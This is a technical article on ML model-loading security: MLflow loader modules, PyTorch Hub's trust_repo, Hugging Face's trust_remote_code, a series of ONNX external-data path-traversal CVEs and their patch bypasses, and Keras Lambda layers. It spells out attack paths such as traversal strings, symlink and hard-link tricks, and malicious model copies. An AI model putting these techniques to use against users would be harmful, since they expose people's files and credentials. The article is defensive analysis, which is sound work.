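On 8 September 2026, HiddenLayer published CVE-2026-79721, which concerns the loader module itself. The attacker only has to supply a model folder containing a Python file and name that file in `loader_module`. If the victim loads that model from a shared MLflow server, MLflow downloads the folder and then imports the file. HiddenLayer scores the flaw 8.6, lists every version since 0.0.1 as affected, and criticizes MLflow for importing the module without an allowlist or trust check. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) reproduces the CVE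 record, which lists no fixed version.

Whether this attack exploits a flaw is debatable. It uses the loader module as MLflow's documentation describes, but someone who calls a function named `load_model` may not expect it to run a stranger's program. An allowlist of MLflow's own loaders would stop HiddenLayer's example, but it would also block every custom loader, and MLflow would still have to deal with the code folder.

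Version 3.18.0, which Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) dates to 4 November, added a way to refuse such models. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* explains that when users set `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION` to false, MLflow refuses pickled models, models saved as scripts and models with a code folder. It also refuses to load any model as a PyFunc, even one that uses MLflow's own loader. Users can still load some models through their original flavour, for example with `mlflow.pytorch.load_model`.

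Few organisations that serve models with MLflow are likely to use this protection, because it also disables the `mlflow models serve` command. The setting is true by default, to avoid breaking existing programs. Turning off an older setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`, blocks only pickle, so someone who did this for safety can still load a hostile loader module.

Databricks' own platform skips most of these checks even if the user sets the new option to false. MLflow's developers justify this by pointing out that Databricks protects stored models from unauthorised changes. That helps against someone tampering with a colleague's model, but not against a malicious model that the colleague downloaded and stored there.

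MLflow's developers advise allowing model code only for models from trusted sources. *Spark ML Model Security*, the guidance for the machine-learning library in the data-processing system Apache Spark, goes further. It equates loading a model with loading executable code and places the final responsibility on the user or organisation deploying the model. It recommends checking a model's digital signature or hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) and running the model in isolation. A valid signature shows who signed the package and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may still have put malicious code in it.

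## 2018–2023: Code downloaded from model repositories, and the flags that ask for consent

Companies mostly use model packages to deploy models they trained themselves, but a researcher who publishes a new architecture is sharing it with strangers whose copy of the library can't build it yet. The library's maintainers may take months to add the missing code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) that until then, every user would have to rewrite the architecture by hand.

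Many researchers publish Python files alongside the weights, and the loader downloads and runs them. PyTorch has offered this since 2018 and Hugging Face since 2021. Both now use a consent flag, but for years PyTorch ran the code without one.

### PyTorch Hub

PyTorch introduced PyTorch Hub in December 2018, in the release notes for PyTorch 1.0, *JIT Compiler, Faster Distributed, C++ Frontend*, to make research easier to reproduce. PyTorch (2019) noted in a fuller announcement the following June that many papers came with code and trained models but still left users with several steps to work out. PyTorch Hub reduces those steps to one line of Python.

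Authors who share models through PyTorch Hub keep them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rather than on PyTorch Hub itself. They add a file called `hubconf.py` to the repository. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), this file lists the packages a model needs and defines one or more *entry points*, which are Python functions that return a model.

When a user calls `torch.hub.load("pytorch/vision", "resnet50")`, PyTorch downloads that GitHub repository as a zip archive and unpacks it into a cache folder. It then imports `hubconf.py` and calls the function `resnet50`. As with an MLflow loader module, the import alone runs code, so malicious code can run before PyTorch calls `resnet50`. Listing a repository's models with `torch.hub.list` or reading a model's instructions with `torch.hub.help` also imports `hubconf.py` and therefore runs the repository's code.

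PyTorch's developers review models before listing them on the PyTorch Hub web page, but Digregorio and colleagues note that the loader accepts any public GitHub repository, listed or not, and that PyTorch does no automated scanning.

In PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, the developers acknowledged that the loader simply assumed users trusted the repository. They added an option called `trust_repo`, which arrived in version 1.12 in June 2022. It has three settings that matter today:

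- `True` runs the code without asking and adds the repository to a list of trusted ones.
- `False` asks the user at the keyboard whether to trust the repository. It doesn't refuse outright, as the name might suggest.
- `"check"` asks only if the repository isn't already trusted. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* also contains a short list of trusted GitHub accounts, including PyTorch's own.

For almost four years, the default was none of these settings, so `trust_repo` protected only people who knew about it and turned it on. By default, PyTorch printed a warning and ran the code without giving the user a chance to refuse. PyTorch planned to make `"check"` the default in version 2.0, released in March 2023, but did so only in version 2.11, in March 2026.

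The trusted list records repositories but not the versions of their code, so PyTorch won't prompt the user again if the owner of a trusted repository later adds malicious code.

### One call to Transformers, step by step

Transformers added a similar feature in version 4.11.0, which Hugging Face's *release notes* (2021) date to 27 September 2021. Hugging Face called the feature experimental, warned that it would run downloaded code on the user's machine, and required users to set `trust_remote_code` from the start. Siddiq and colleagues give earlier dates for both flags, but the release notes and PyTorch's documentation contradict them.

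Transformers had no code of its own for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, when it came out in January 2025. Someone who loaded it then with `from_pretrained`, the library's usual loading function, set off these steps:

1. Transformers downloaded `config.json` and read it as plain data. At this point no code from the repository had run.
2. It found the `auto_map` field, which matches the library's general-purpose classes to classes in the repository. The entry for `AutoConfig` was `configuration_deepseek.DeepseekV3Config`, meaning the class `DeepseekV3Config` in the file `configuration_deepseek.py`.
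3. It checked for consent. If the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, it carried on. If the user hadn't set the flag, it asked at the keyboard and stopped with an error if it got no answer.
4. It downloaded the Python file to a cache folder, along with any other files in the repository that the file imported. If the code needed a package that wasn't installed, Transformers stopped and suggested a command for installing it.
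5. It imported the file, which ran the code in it, and then fetched the class by name.
6. It repeated the process for the model's own class, built the network and filled it with the trained weights.

The downloaded code has all the user's permissions, and the model's class runs again at every prediction.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, found that Transformers had reversed steps 3 and 4 for one kind of file, saving it to disk before asking for consent. Other flaws let code run without consent.

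A repository can supply custom code for some components and use the Transformers library's existing code for others. *Getting a custom PyTorch LLM onto the Hugging Face Hub* (Thomas, 2026) describes publishing a home-made language model that used the GPT-2 tokenizer already in Transformers, so only the model needed custom code. Custom tokenizers need a similar setup and can run code in the same way.

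### What pinning a revision does

By default, Transformers loads the latest version of a repository, so the owner can change the code after a user has reviewed it. Hugging Face therefore recommends setting the `revision` option to a *commit hash*, an identifier that the version-control system Git computes from the files and their history. Any change to the code produces a new hash, so a user who specifies the old hash keeps getting the code they reviewed.

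An early version of Hugging Face's guide made an exception for users who fully trust a model's authors. That exception is unwise, because an attacker can take over a trusted author's account. Siddiq and colleagues include such takeovers in their threat model and note that people are more willing to turn on the flag for a well-known publisher. Pinning a version before the takeover would protect a user from the altered code.

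Pinning does not protect against code that was already malicious when the user pinned it. It works properly only with a commit hash, since an owner can move a branch or tag to different code. PyTorch Hub is weaker here because PyTorch tells authors to publish models from a branch or tag, not from an arbitrary commit.

The code may also be in a second repository, which an `auto_map` entry can point to and which the user has to pin separately with `code_revision`. Pinned code can also download further files when it runs. Siddiq and colleagues' analysis of custom code on Hugging Face produced 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads from the Hub, which their tool gives when code doesn't specify a fixed version. A user could pin such a repository correctly and still receive new, unreviewed files each time the code runs.

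### The case for and against the flag

The best argument for `trust_remote_code` is that people would run the code anyway. Without the feature, anyone eager to try a new model would copy the author's repository and run its scripts by hand, probably with no warning and no pinned version. The feature lets them use the model on the day it comes out, through the same functions as any other model. They have to explicitly allow the code to run, and they can read it first.

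The safe default doesn't inconvenience most people, since fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code. But that figure is a share of repositories, not downloads, so it may understate how often people encounter the flag when they try prominent new models.

The flag's main weakness is that it is all or nothing, so a user can't let a model define its own layers while blocking its access to files and the network. If the library has no code of its own for the model, a user who refuses consent can't use the model. Siddiq and colleagues compared five platforms and found none that fully isolates custom code while a model loads.

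Users may also turn the flag on without thinking, because a model's page, its *model card*, often has sample code to copy. Hugging Face shows a banner about `trust_remote_code`, but Siddiq and colleagues report that no warning appears beside the sample code. They describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds hostile code and uploads the result as an improved version. A victim who pastes the sample code consents to running the model's Python files without having read them. Even a careful reader could miss one altered line among hundreds that manipulate arrays of numbers.

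These are good reasons not to rely on the flag, but they don't justify removing it, because users would go back to running scripts by hand. Turning it on is equivalent to installing a program from whoever controls the repository. The flag prevents code from running unexpectedly, but users need isolation to limit what the code can do.

### How much custom code there is

Siddiq and colleagues examined models from Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the general model-sharing sites OpenCSG and ModelScope, and OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision projects. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the `custom_code` tag or contained Python files with certain names, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. For OpenMMLab, they included every repository.

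The table gives their counts, followed by the share of those repositories in which each analysis tool found something.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
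| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

A file name is only a rough guide to whether a model needs custom code. The search included `__init__.py`, which appears in almost every Python package, so some of these repositories may load without the flag.

Repositories with custom code have become much more common on Hugging Face, which gained dozens a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peaks to major releases such as DeepSeek-R1, but their only evidence is that the dates match. Their explanation is clearer for OpenCSG, where 3,863 such repositories appeared in August 2024, after the site introduced a tool for copying repositories from elsewhere in bulk. Copying can spread hostile code to a site with weaker checks. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, but OpenCSG has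 no documented malware scanning.

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many were training scripts or leftovers that the loader never touches. The researchers therefore traced which functions could call which others, starting from the files that a loader opens first. They found that 67,009 files, or 52%, could run while a model loads, and analysed only those. The true number may be higher, because this kind of tracing can miss imports that Python code chooses while it is running.

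### What the analysis tools found

Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL search source code for risky patterns, most of which are careless programming rather than attacks. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false. Bandit flags them because Python can skip these checks in one of its modes, but it rates them low severity, and they are normal in research code. The most common high-severity finding, a web-security setting in the Jinja template engine, appeared 56 times among roughly 95,000 findings.

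CodeQL's results are even more lopsided, with about 98% of its alerts on Hugging Face concerning *timing attacks*, in which an attacker works out a secret by measuring how long a program takes to compare it with a guess. Many of these alerts may be false alarms, because language-model code is full of variables called `token`, a word that in other programs often means a login secret.

Semgrep's findings are more relevant to loading. On Hugging Face, 65% of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe ways of turning stored data back into objects, mostly pickle. It also found hundreds of uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. Custom code written by an honest author can therefore bring back the risk of pickle, even in a repository whose main weights are in safetensors. If that code opens a pickle file, an attacker who can replace the file can run code without altering any Python.

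The researchers ran YARA, a tool that looks for known signs of malware, with 7,657 rules. On Hugging Face, 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design. The next most common were for text associated with detecting virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine to avoid being studied, but some legitimate software also checks for one. In their conclusion, the researchers call these matches malicious code, but in their results section they state that they do not confirm malicious behaviour.

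The study measured how many repositories could run code on a user's machine. It found no confirmed attack among them, but that doesn't show the code is safe. The researchers also tried four scanners, including ModelScan, that they describe as widely used by Hugging Face to check uploads. The scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine weights files, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the Python files beside them are safe.

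### What developers misunderstand

To find out what developers think of the flags, Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions, nearly 90% of them from GitHub. None of the PyTorch Hub forum posts they collected were relevant, so the findings are mostly about `trust_remote_code`.

Some developers believed that the flag only let Transformers read a model's metadata, which is dangerous because they didn't know they were running a program. Others confused the flag with pinning, and thought that choosing a revision also granted trust, or that granting trust also fixed the revision. This confusion is dangerous too, because they may have thought they had fixed the version when they hadn't.

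Many complaints were about getting the flag to work. Some tools that call Transformers didn't pass the flag on, so models failed to load even though the user had consented. Developers also had trouble on commercial hosting services that restrict remote code, and some competitions banned the flag. A few people got around these problems by copying and editing the model's files, or by changing the library. Those workarounds can leave them with code that nobody updates, and are no safer than using the flag unless someone reads the code first.

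The discussions show which mistakes people make but not how common they are, because developers who understand the flag and have no trouble with it have little reason to post. Sorting the posts also took a lot of judgement, and the two researchers who selected them agreed only moderately on which were relevant.

### Reducing the need for custom code

Many developers in these discussions wanted Hugging Face to add the architectures to Transformers itself. When that happens, the library's maintainers review the code, and users get it with the next release without needing the flag. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution* notes that outside developers and researchers contribute many of the library's models.

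Adding an architecture to Transformers takes time. DeepSeek published its experimental V3.2 model in September 2025, but Transformers didn't include the architecture until version 5.11.0 in 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Release v5.11.0*. Reviewers are also in short supply, and Hugging Face describes its maintainers as overwhelmed by contributions written by AI agents. Authors who want people to use a model immediately will still have a reason to publish their own code.

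Adding an architecture to Transformers doesn't remove the old Python files from model repositories. The library can still use a repository's version if the user sets the flag, so someone who copies outdated instructions may run downloaded code unnecessarily. Users can avoid this by first trying to load the model without the flag.

Hugging Face went further with its `datasets` library, which downloads training data. A dataset's repository could once include a Python loading script, and attackers took advantage of this. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier study that found nine malicious dataset scripts on the Hub. Version 4.0 of the library, released in July 2025, dropped support for loading scripts and `trust_remote_code`. Most dataset authors can instead run their script once and publish the resulting tables. Custom model code is harder to eliminate because it has to run every time someone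 uses the model.

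## 2022–2026: ONNX operators, extension libraries and external data files

Developers can share a model without sharing Python code by exporting it to ONNX, a format Microsoft and Facebook launched in 2017. The exporter translates the model's calculations into ONNX's published operators, and any program that implements those operators can run the result.

The ONNX project's `onnx` Python package reads, checks, edits and saves these files. People normally make predictions with a separate *inference engine*, such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. The package and the engine each have their own code for opening models, so a fix in one doesn't protect users of the other.

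### What the standard operators can't do

Most ONNX operators do arithmetic on arrays, and a few handle text or repeat part of the graph. None of the standard ones opens a file, contacts a server or starts a program, so an attacker can't use them for the attacks that TensorFlow's file operators allow.

scikit-learn's *Model persistence* compares five ways of saving a model and calls ONNX the "most secure option". Three of the others use pickle. The fourth, skops.io, rebuilds Python objects and leaves the user to decide which types to trust. An ONNX file doesn't rebuild Python objects at all, and the server that runs it doesn't even need Python. The drawbacks are that users can't get the original scikit-learn object back and that the converter doesn't support every model.

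scikit-learn still recommends running ONNX models in a sandbox, because the format can represent arbitrary computations. A hostile graph could repeat a loop indefinitely, for example, or create an array too large for the machine's memory.

### How a custom operator gets its code

Each node in an ONNX graph gives an operator's name and its *domain*, a label that keeps operators with the same name apart. PyTorch gives the example of `Gelu`, a common mathematical function. ONNX has a standard operator with that name, and ONNX Runtime has a different one in the domain `com.microsoft`. That second operator is built into ONNX Runtime, but a model can also use operators that ONNX Runtime has never heard of. According to ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators*, these work as follows:

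1. A developer writes the operator, usually in C++. One part describes its name, inputs and outputs, and another part, the kernel, does the calculation.
2. The developer compiles the operator into a shared library, which must contain a function called `RegisterCustomOps`.
3. The application that will run the model gives ONNX Runtime the path to this library. ONNX Runtime loads the library and calls `RegisterCustomOps`, which adds the new operators to the session's settings.
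4. The application opens the model. ONNX Runtime looks up each domain and name, and stops with an error if it can't find a matching operator.
5. For every prediction, ONNX Runtime calls the kernel's `Compute` function.

The application supplies the library path in step 3, so an attacker who controls only the ONNX file can use any operator the application has registered but can't add a new one.

This protection fails if the attacker also supplies the library. A model's page might tell users to download a `.dll` or `.so` file and register it before opening the model. As with TensorFlow's custom operators, the library's code can do more than calculations, and it can run in step 3, before ONNX Runtime has read the model. Someone inspecting the graph would see only an unfamiliar domain. ONNX Runtime has no equivalent of `trust_remote_code` for this, so users consent to running the library's code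 by registering it.

Many users instead get extra operators from ONNX Runtime Extensions, a well-known package also from Microsoft. Its operators prepare text, images and audio for a model or process the model's output. A Python user installs the package with pip and registers it in the session settings with one function call, which makes its operators available to any model opened with those settings. Some of the operators use other large libraries, such as OpenCV for images, to process data that an attacker may have chosen. An application should therefore register the package only for models that need it.

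A custom operator can also hide a second model. ONNX Runtime's documentation includes an operator called `OpenVINO_Wrapper`, whose node contains a complete digit-recognition model in the format of OpenVINO, Intel's inference software. The kernel extracts that model and runs it with OpenVINO. A scanner that parses only ONNX would find one node containing a large block of data.

Developers can also write operators in Python. In ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions*, the application defines a function that inverts a matrix and registers it as `Inverse`. A model with an `Inverse` node can call that function. The attacker controls the function's input but not its code, so the risk depends on what the developer wrote.

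An older feature, `PyOp`, gave the model more control. A `PyOp` node named a Python module and a class in it, and ONNX Runtime imported the module and called the class. This worked only if ONNX Runtime had been compiled with the feature turned on and the module was already on the user's machine. Microsoft has since deprecated `PyOp` in favour of the extensions package, although ONNX Runtime's operator index still listed a page about it in August 2026.

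### Weights in other files

The main security problem with ONNX has come from how it stores large models. Protocol Buffers, the format ONNX files use, limits a file to 2 gigabytes. Larger models therefore keep their weights in separate files, which ONNX calls *external data*.

For each array of weights stored this way, the model file gives a `location`, which is the path to the data file, and usually an `offset` and a `length`. A 1,000 by 1,000 array of four-byte numbers might have the location `model.data`, an offset of 0 and a length of 4,000,000. The loader looks for `model.data` in the model's folder and reads its first 4,000,000 bytes.

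Whoever made the model also chose the path. Suppose Ana keeps a model in `/home/ana/models/sorter`, and its `location` is `../../.ssh/id_ed25519`. Each `..` goes up one folder, so the path leads from `sorter` to `models`, then to `ana`, and then to Ana's private login key in `.ssh`. If the loader doesn't check the path, it reads the key as if it were weights.

The key is now in the model's memory on Ana's computer, but the attacker doesn't have it yet. If Ana never shares the loaded model or its output, nothing leaks. The danger is greater for an online service that converts uploaded models to another format, because it would return the key among the converted weights. A service that runs uploaded models is also exposed, since a graph can copy its weights to its output. OSV's *ONNX* (2026), an advisory about one such flaw, warns that a single malicious model is enough to steal secrets silently,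 but this is true only if the attacker can get the data back.

An attacker who can write files has less need for a way to get data back from the victim's machine. When a program saves a model with external data, `location` determines where the weights go. An attacker who chose both the path and the weights can write their own data to a file outside the model's folder, such as the list of keys allowed to log in. This is the most direct way for an ONNX file to lead to code execution, but the victim has to save the model as well as load it. Tools that compress or convert models routinely do both.

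### Fixes and bypasses in the onnx package

OSV's *CVE-2022-25882* (2023) describes the simplest version of the attack, which uses the path `../../../etc/passwd` to reach the list of user accounts on a Linux machine. ONNX's developers fixed it in version 1.13.0 with a function that removed any dots and slashes from the start of a path. This changed the example to `etc/passwd`, which the loader would look for inside the model's folder. The developers noted in a code comment that the method was "very basic and should be expanded".

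HiddenLayer bypassed the first patch with the path `external_data/../../secret`. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) explains that the function left this path unchanged because it starts with an ordinary folder name. The path then goes up two levels, out of the model's folder. Absolute Windows paths, such as those starting with `C:\`, got through for the same reason. NVD's *CVE-2024-27318 Detail* also records the flaw as a bypass of that patch.

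Those fixes were for loading, but in 2025 a researcher found that ONNX's function for saving external data also accepted paths outside the folder. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-51480* (2025), attackers could use this to overwrite arbitrary files.

By 2026, the loader rejected absolute paths and any path that still contained `..` after simplification. Attackers could still reach files outside the model's folder through a *symbolic link*, a small file that redirects programs to another path, because the link's own path looks normal. The loader checked that the data file was a regular file, but the check followed symbolic links and examined the file they led to, so a link called `model.data` that pointed to a password file passed. Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* describes a realistic attack in which the victim unpacks an archive containing a model and a link, then loads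 the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) lists version 1.21.0 as the fix.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) almost certainly describes the same flaw, since it identifies the same function as the cause. Counting ONNX's CVEs therefore slightly overstates the number of separate flaws.

CVE-2026-34446 involves *hard links*. A hard link is a second name for a file already on the disk. It is difficult to detect because, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2241* (2026), it looks exactly like a regular file. But hard links are also harder to use in an attack. A hard link to Ana's key must be on the same disk as the key, so the attacker needs access to Ana's machine or an unpacking tool that will create the link.

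The last flaw in this series was again in how ONNX saves models. ONNX checked whether the data file existed and then opened it in a separate step, without refusing symbolic links. In the test reproduced in Corgea's *ONNX*, a "sensitive" file grew from 33 bytes to 40,033 when the researchers saved a model through a link, because ONNX appended the weights to it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw a CVE number in August 2026 in *ONNX symlink-following and path-traversal arbitrary file write*, months after version 1.21.0 had fixed it. The attacker needs permission to write to the folder where the victim saves the model. To add a working login key, the attacker would also have to control the weights.

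The researchers mentioned a possible way to write outside the folder on Windows too. Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in onnx* (2026) listed it separately in April and rated it high severity. This part of their report is weak because they worked on Linux and hadn't fully verified it. The code rejected an absolute path only if it had more than one part, so `C:\` alone would pass. But `C:\` is a folder, and ONNX can't write weights to it as if it were a file.

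| Flaw | Way out of the folder | Effect | Affected versions | Severity | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | `..` at the start of the path | Read | Before 1.13.0 | 7.5 | OSV |
| CVE-2024-27318 | `..` later in the path, or a Windows absolute path | Read | 1.4.0 to 1.15.0 | 5.5 | HiddenLayer |
| CVE-2025-51480 | `..` in the path when saving | Write | 1.17.0 | 8.8 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-27489 | Symbolic link | Read | Before 1.21.0 | 8.7 | OSV |
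| CVE-2026-34446 | Hard link | Read | Before 1.21.0 | 5.5 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-34447 | Symbolic link | Read | Before 1.21.0 | 5.5 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-49114 | Symbolic link when saving | Write | Before 1.21.0 | 7.1 | CISA |

The two entries for symbolic links have very different scores, partly because they are based on different scenarios. The score of 8.7 is for an attack over a network that needs no action by a user, which fits a service that opens uploaded models automatically. The score of 5.5 is for an attack that requires a person to open the file on their own machine. The higher score also uses a newer version of the scoring system.

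### ONNX Runtime's own fixes

ONNX Runtime had a similar flaw in its own loader. Safety's *PyPI* (2026) reports that, until version 1.24.1, a model could use an absolute path or `..` to read files outside its folder. Aikido's *onnxruntime is vulnerable to Path Traversal* rates the risk as medium and lists versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 as affected, while Safety lists every version before 1.24.1.

The fix stopped some legitimate models from loading. Hugging Face's download cache stores the actual files in one folder and puts symbolic links to them in another, where users open the model. ONNX Runtime followed the link to the weights and refused to load them because they were outside the folder the user had opened. Version 1.24.2 also accepts weights from the folder that holds the real model file.

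Microsoft's developers then had to close several other gaps:

- An application can pass ONNX Runtime a model that is already in memory, without a file path. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* explains that paths containing `..` could get through if the application hadn't also specified a folder for external data. Version 1.24.3 fixed this.
- For models in memory, ONNX Runtime still checked only the text of the path and ignored symbolic links. ONNX Runtime's *Cleanup external data path validation* corrected that, and the change arrived in version 1.25.0.
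- *Sparse* arrays, which save space by storing only the values that aren't zero, had no path check at all until May 2026. In ONNX Runtime's *Validate sparse tensor external file paths*, the developers also noted that a sparse array could make the program read arbitrary parts of its own memory, and left that problem for a later change.
- Version 1.29.0, released in August 2026, fixed another path traversal flaw. ONNX Runtime's release notes place it in the code that puts new weights into an existing TensorRT engine.

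### How well the current defence works

ONNX's *External Data Security* describes the checks that the `onnx` package now makes before it reads external data. The package follows any links in the path and confirms that the final location is inside the model's folder. It refuses a data file that is itself a symbolic link or that has more than one hard link. Finally, it opens the file without following links. On recent versions of Linux, the operating system checks the path and opens the file in a single step, so an attacker can't swap the file between the check and the opening. When saving, the package skips some of the early checks because the file may not exist yet, but it still checks the folder and opens the file safely.

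The package also checks the other values stored with the path. Corgea describes CVE-2026-34445, in which a model file could list an array's length as 9 petabytes and crash the program that tried to load it. The package now compares the listed length with the actual file size.

These checks cover every route in the table, but they protect only files outside the model's folder. If Ana saves a model directly in `/home/ana`, its `location` can be `.ssh/id_ed25519`. The package would read that file because the path contains no `..` or link and stays inside the model's folder. The guarantees in ONNX (2026) do not cover files that the user has given the model's folder access to. Users can avoid the problem by keeping each downloaded model in its own folder.

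The project's tests are also incomplete because they skip symbolic and hard links on Windows. The Windows checks may work, but a future change could break them without anyone noticing.

The ONNX project's second Python library, onnx-ir, is for inspecting and transforming models. It checks external data paths only if the developer sets the `base_dir` option, which is empty by default. In its documentation, the project tells developers to set this option whenever they load an untrusted model. Even then, onnx-ir checks the file and opens it in two separate steps, so an attacker who can change files on the same machine could swap the file in the brief gap between them.

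### A download function that could skip its warning

The `onnx` package used to include `onnx.hub.load`, which downloaded models from GitHub. Like PyTorch Hub with `trust_repo`, it asked the user before downloading from an unrecognised repository. According to Corgea's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()*, a developer who set `silent=True`, perhaps only to reduce screen output, also turned off this prompt.

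The function compared each download with a published hash, but the hash came from the same repository as the model. An attacker who controlled the repository could change both, so the check could detect a damaged download but not a malicious one.

OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 and lists versions up to 1.20.1 as affected. The score seems high, since the flaw alone only lets an unreviewed model onto the machine. A plain ONNX model doesn't run code on loading, so the attacker would need a second flaw, such as the one with symbolic links. ONNX's developers fixed the flaw by removing the feature.

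### Status in December 2026

An ONNX file that uses only standard operators has no intended way to run an attacker's code, but it could still do so by exploiting a memory bug in the software that processes it. For example, ONNX Runtime 1.24.3 fixed a bug that could cause reads and writes beyond the memory set aside for an array. Attackers can sometimes use such bugs to run code, although the release notes don't say that anyone has done so here. Version 1.25.0 fixed many similar bugs. The `onnx` package has also had memory bugs, including GitLab's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026), which could cause it to read 16 bytes too many while converting a model to another version of the format.

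ONNX's developers promise more than TensorFlow's do, since they aim to make reading, checking and converting an untrusted model safe from memory errors. The promise doesn't cover running the model to make predictions. The developers warn that the package's own simple engine, meant as a reference for other developers, isn't yet safe for untrusted models, and an ONNX draft from February 2026 leaves responsibility for ONNX Runtime's security to Microsoft.

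Preventing unwanted file access depends on keeping software up to date. Version 1.21.0 of the `onnx` package fixed the flaws involving links, and version 1.22.0 closed a remaining gap between checking a file and opening it. However, older versions stay in use for a long time. Debian's *CVE-2026-27489* shows that in spring 2026 Debian's stable Linux release still included version 1.17.0, which was vulnerable to the symbolic-link attack. Debian's developers considered it a minor issue. ONNX Runtime users need version 1.29.0 or later to get all the path fixes. Its developers found a new unchecked route as recently as August, so there may be others.

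## 2023–2024: Keras Lambda layers and the introduction of safe mode

An ONNX file can't contain a Python function, but a Keras file can, as part of a Lambda layer.

Some image models expect pixel values between 0 and 1, but photographs store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A developer can add a Lambda layer with the function `lambda x: x / 255` so that the model accepts ordinary photographs. (`lambda` is Python's keyword for a short unnamed function.) Keras' *Lambda layer* recommends these layers for simple operations and quick experiments.

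### Why the function is in the file

For a standard `Dense` layer, the file needs only the class name and settings such as the number of units, because Keras already includes the code. Keras doesn't include the author's division function, so it has to save the function itself in the file.

Python compiles a function into *bytecode*, a sequence of simple instructions, before running it. Keras packs this bytecode with `marshal`, the module Python uses for its own compiled files. It then converts the result to base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that it can be stored in the model's JSON configuration. The configuration also includes the function's default arguments and any values the function takes from the surrounding code.

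HiddenLayer found an example in `exploit.h5`, a file uploaded to the malware-checking site VirusTotal on Christmas Day 2022. One of its functions only printed the word "INFECTED", and HiddenLayer thinks a researcher was probably testing antivirus products. The base64 text that HiddenLayer reproduced from the file decodes to a different, harmless function for padding images. That function's settings, 7 and 1, appear next to the text, and the bytecode includes the path to the source file on its author's computer.

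The Keras 2 source file *lambda_layer.py* shows that a Lambda layer can contain up to three functions: the main one, one that calculates the shape of the output, and one that marks parts of the input to ignore. Anyone inspecting a model should check all three, but the sample script in JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* extracts only the main one.

### Marshal is not pickle

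Keras stores the code in a Lambda layer with marshal, not pickle. People often mistakenly call it pickled code, as Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9905* and Digregorio and colleagues do. Python can call functions named in a pickle file while reading the file, whereas marshal stores a function's instructions, and reading them back doesn't run them. Oligo Security writes that marshal, like pickle, can execute code on loading, but the code runs only because Keras later calls the restored function. A scanner that looks only for pickle's instructions will therefore find none in a Lambda layer.

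Bytecode also depends on the version of Python. Python's documentation warns that marshal may be unable to read data written by a different version, so an attacker has to guess which version the victim uses. Keras originally treated this as the main drawback of Lambda layers. Its documentation called the bytecode "fundamentally non-portable", and a later revision, which TensorFlow also publishes, added "and potentially unsafe".

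### When the function runs

Before 2023, many people saved Keras models in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, usually with the extension `.h5`. Loading one of these files works as follows:

1. Keras reads the configuration, which is JSON text stored alongside the weights.
2. It creates each layer from its entry in the configuration. For a Lambda layer, it decodes the text and turns the bytecode back into an ordinary Python function, which hasn't run yet.
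3. It connects the layers. To find out what each layer produces, Keras passes a placeholder through the network, and this calls the Lambda layer's function.
4. It fills the layers with the trained weights.

The author's code therefore runs in step 3, before the user has given the model any data. It can import any module and has all the user's permissions. If the configuration doesn't include the input shape, Keras may have to delay step 3 until the first real input arrives.

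An attacker needs only the first call to the function. The function may not run again at every prediction, because Keras with TensorFlow normally calls it once more to record its operations as a graph, then reuses the graph.

According to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.saving.save_model*, a SavedModel made with Keras contains each layer's configuration and, by default, a graph of its calculations. The configuration is in `keras_metadata.pb`, and for a Lambda layer it includes the bytecode. When Keras 2's `load_model` opens the folder, it rebuilds the layers from that file, and JFrog warns that malicious code in them runs at load time. TensorFlow's own loader, `tf.saved_model.load`, uses the graphs and ignores the bytecode, so the Lambda layer's Python code doesn't run, but any file operators in the graph still can.

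### The .keras archive

In March 2023, TensorFlow (2023) announced version 2.12, which introduced a new format for Keras models. A `.keras` file is a zip archive with three main parts. `config.json` describes the layers and how they connect, `model.weights.h5` holds the weights, still in HDF5, and a small metadata file records details such as the Keras version. The description of the layers is now in a separate file, readable in a text editor.

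Each object in `config.json` has an entry with its class name, the module that contains the class, and the object's settings. In *Save, serialize, and export models*, Kovelamudi and Chollet give the example of an `L1` regularizer, which discourages large weights. Its entry contains the module `keras.regularizers`, the class `L1` and a strength of 0.005. Keras finds the class and creates the object with that setting.

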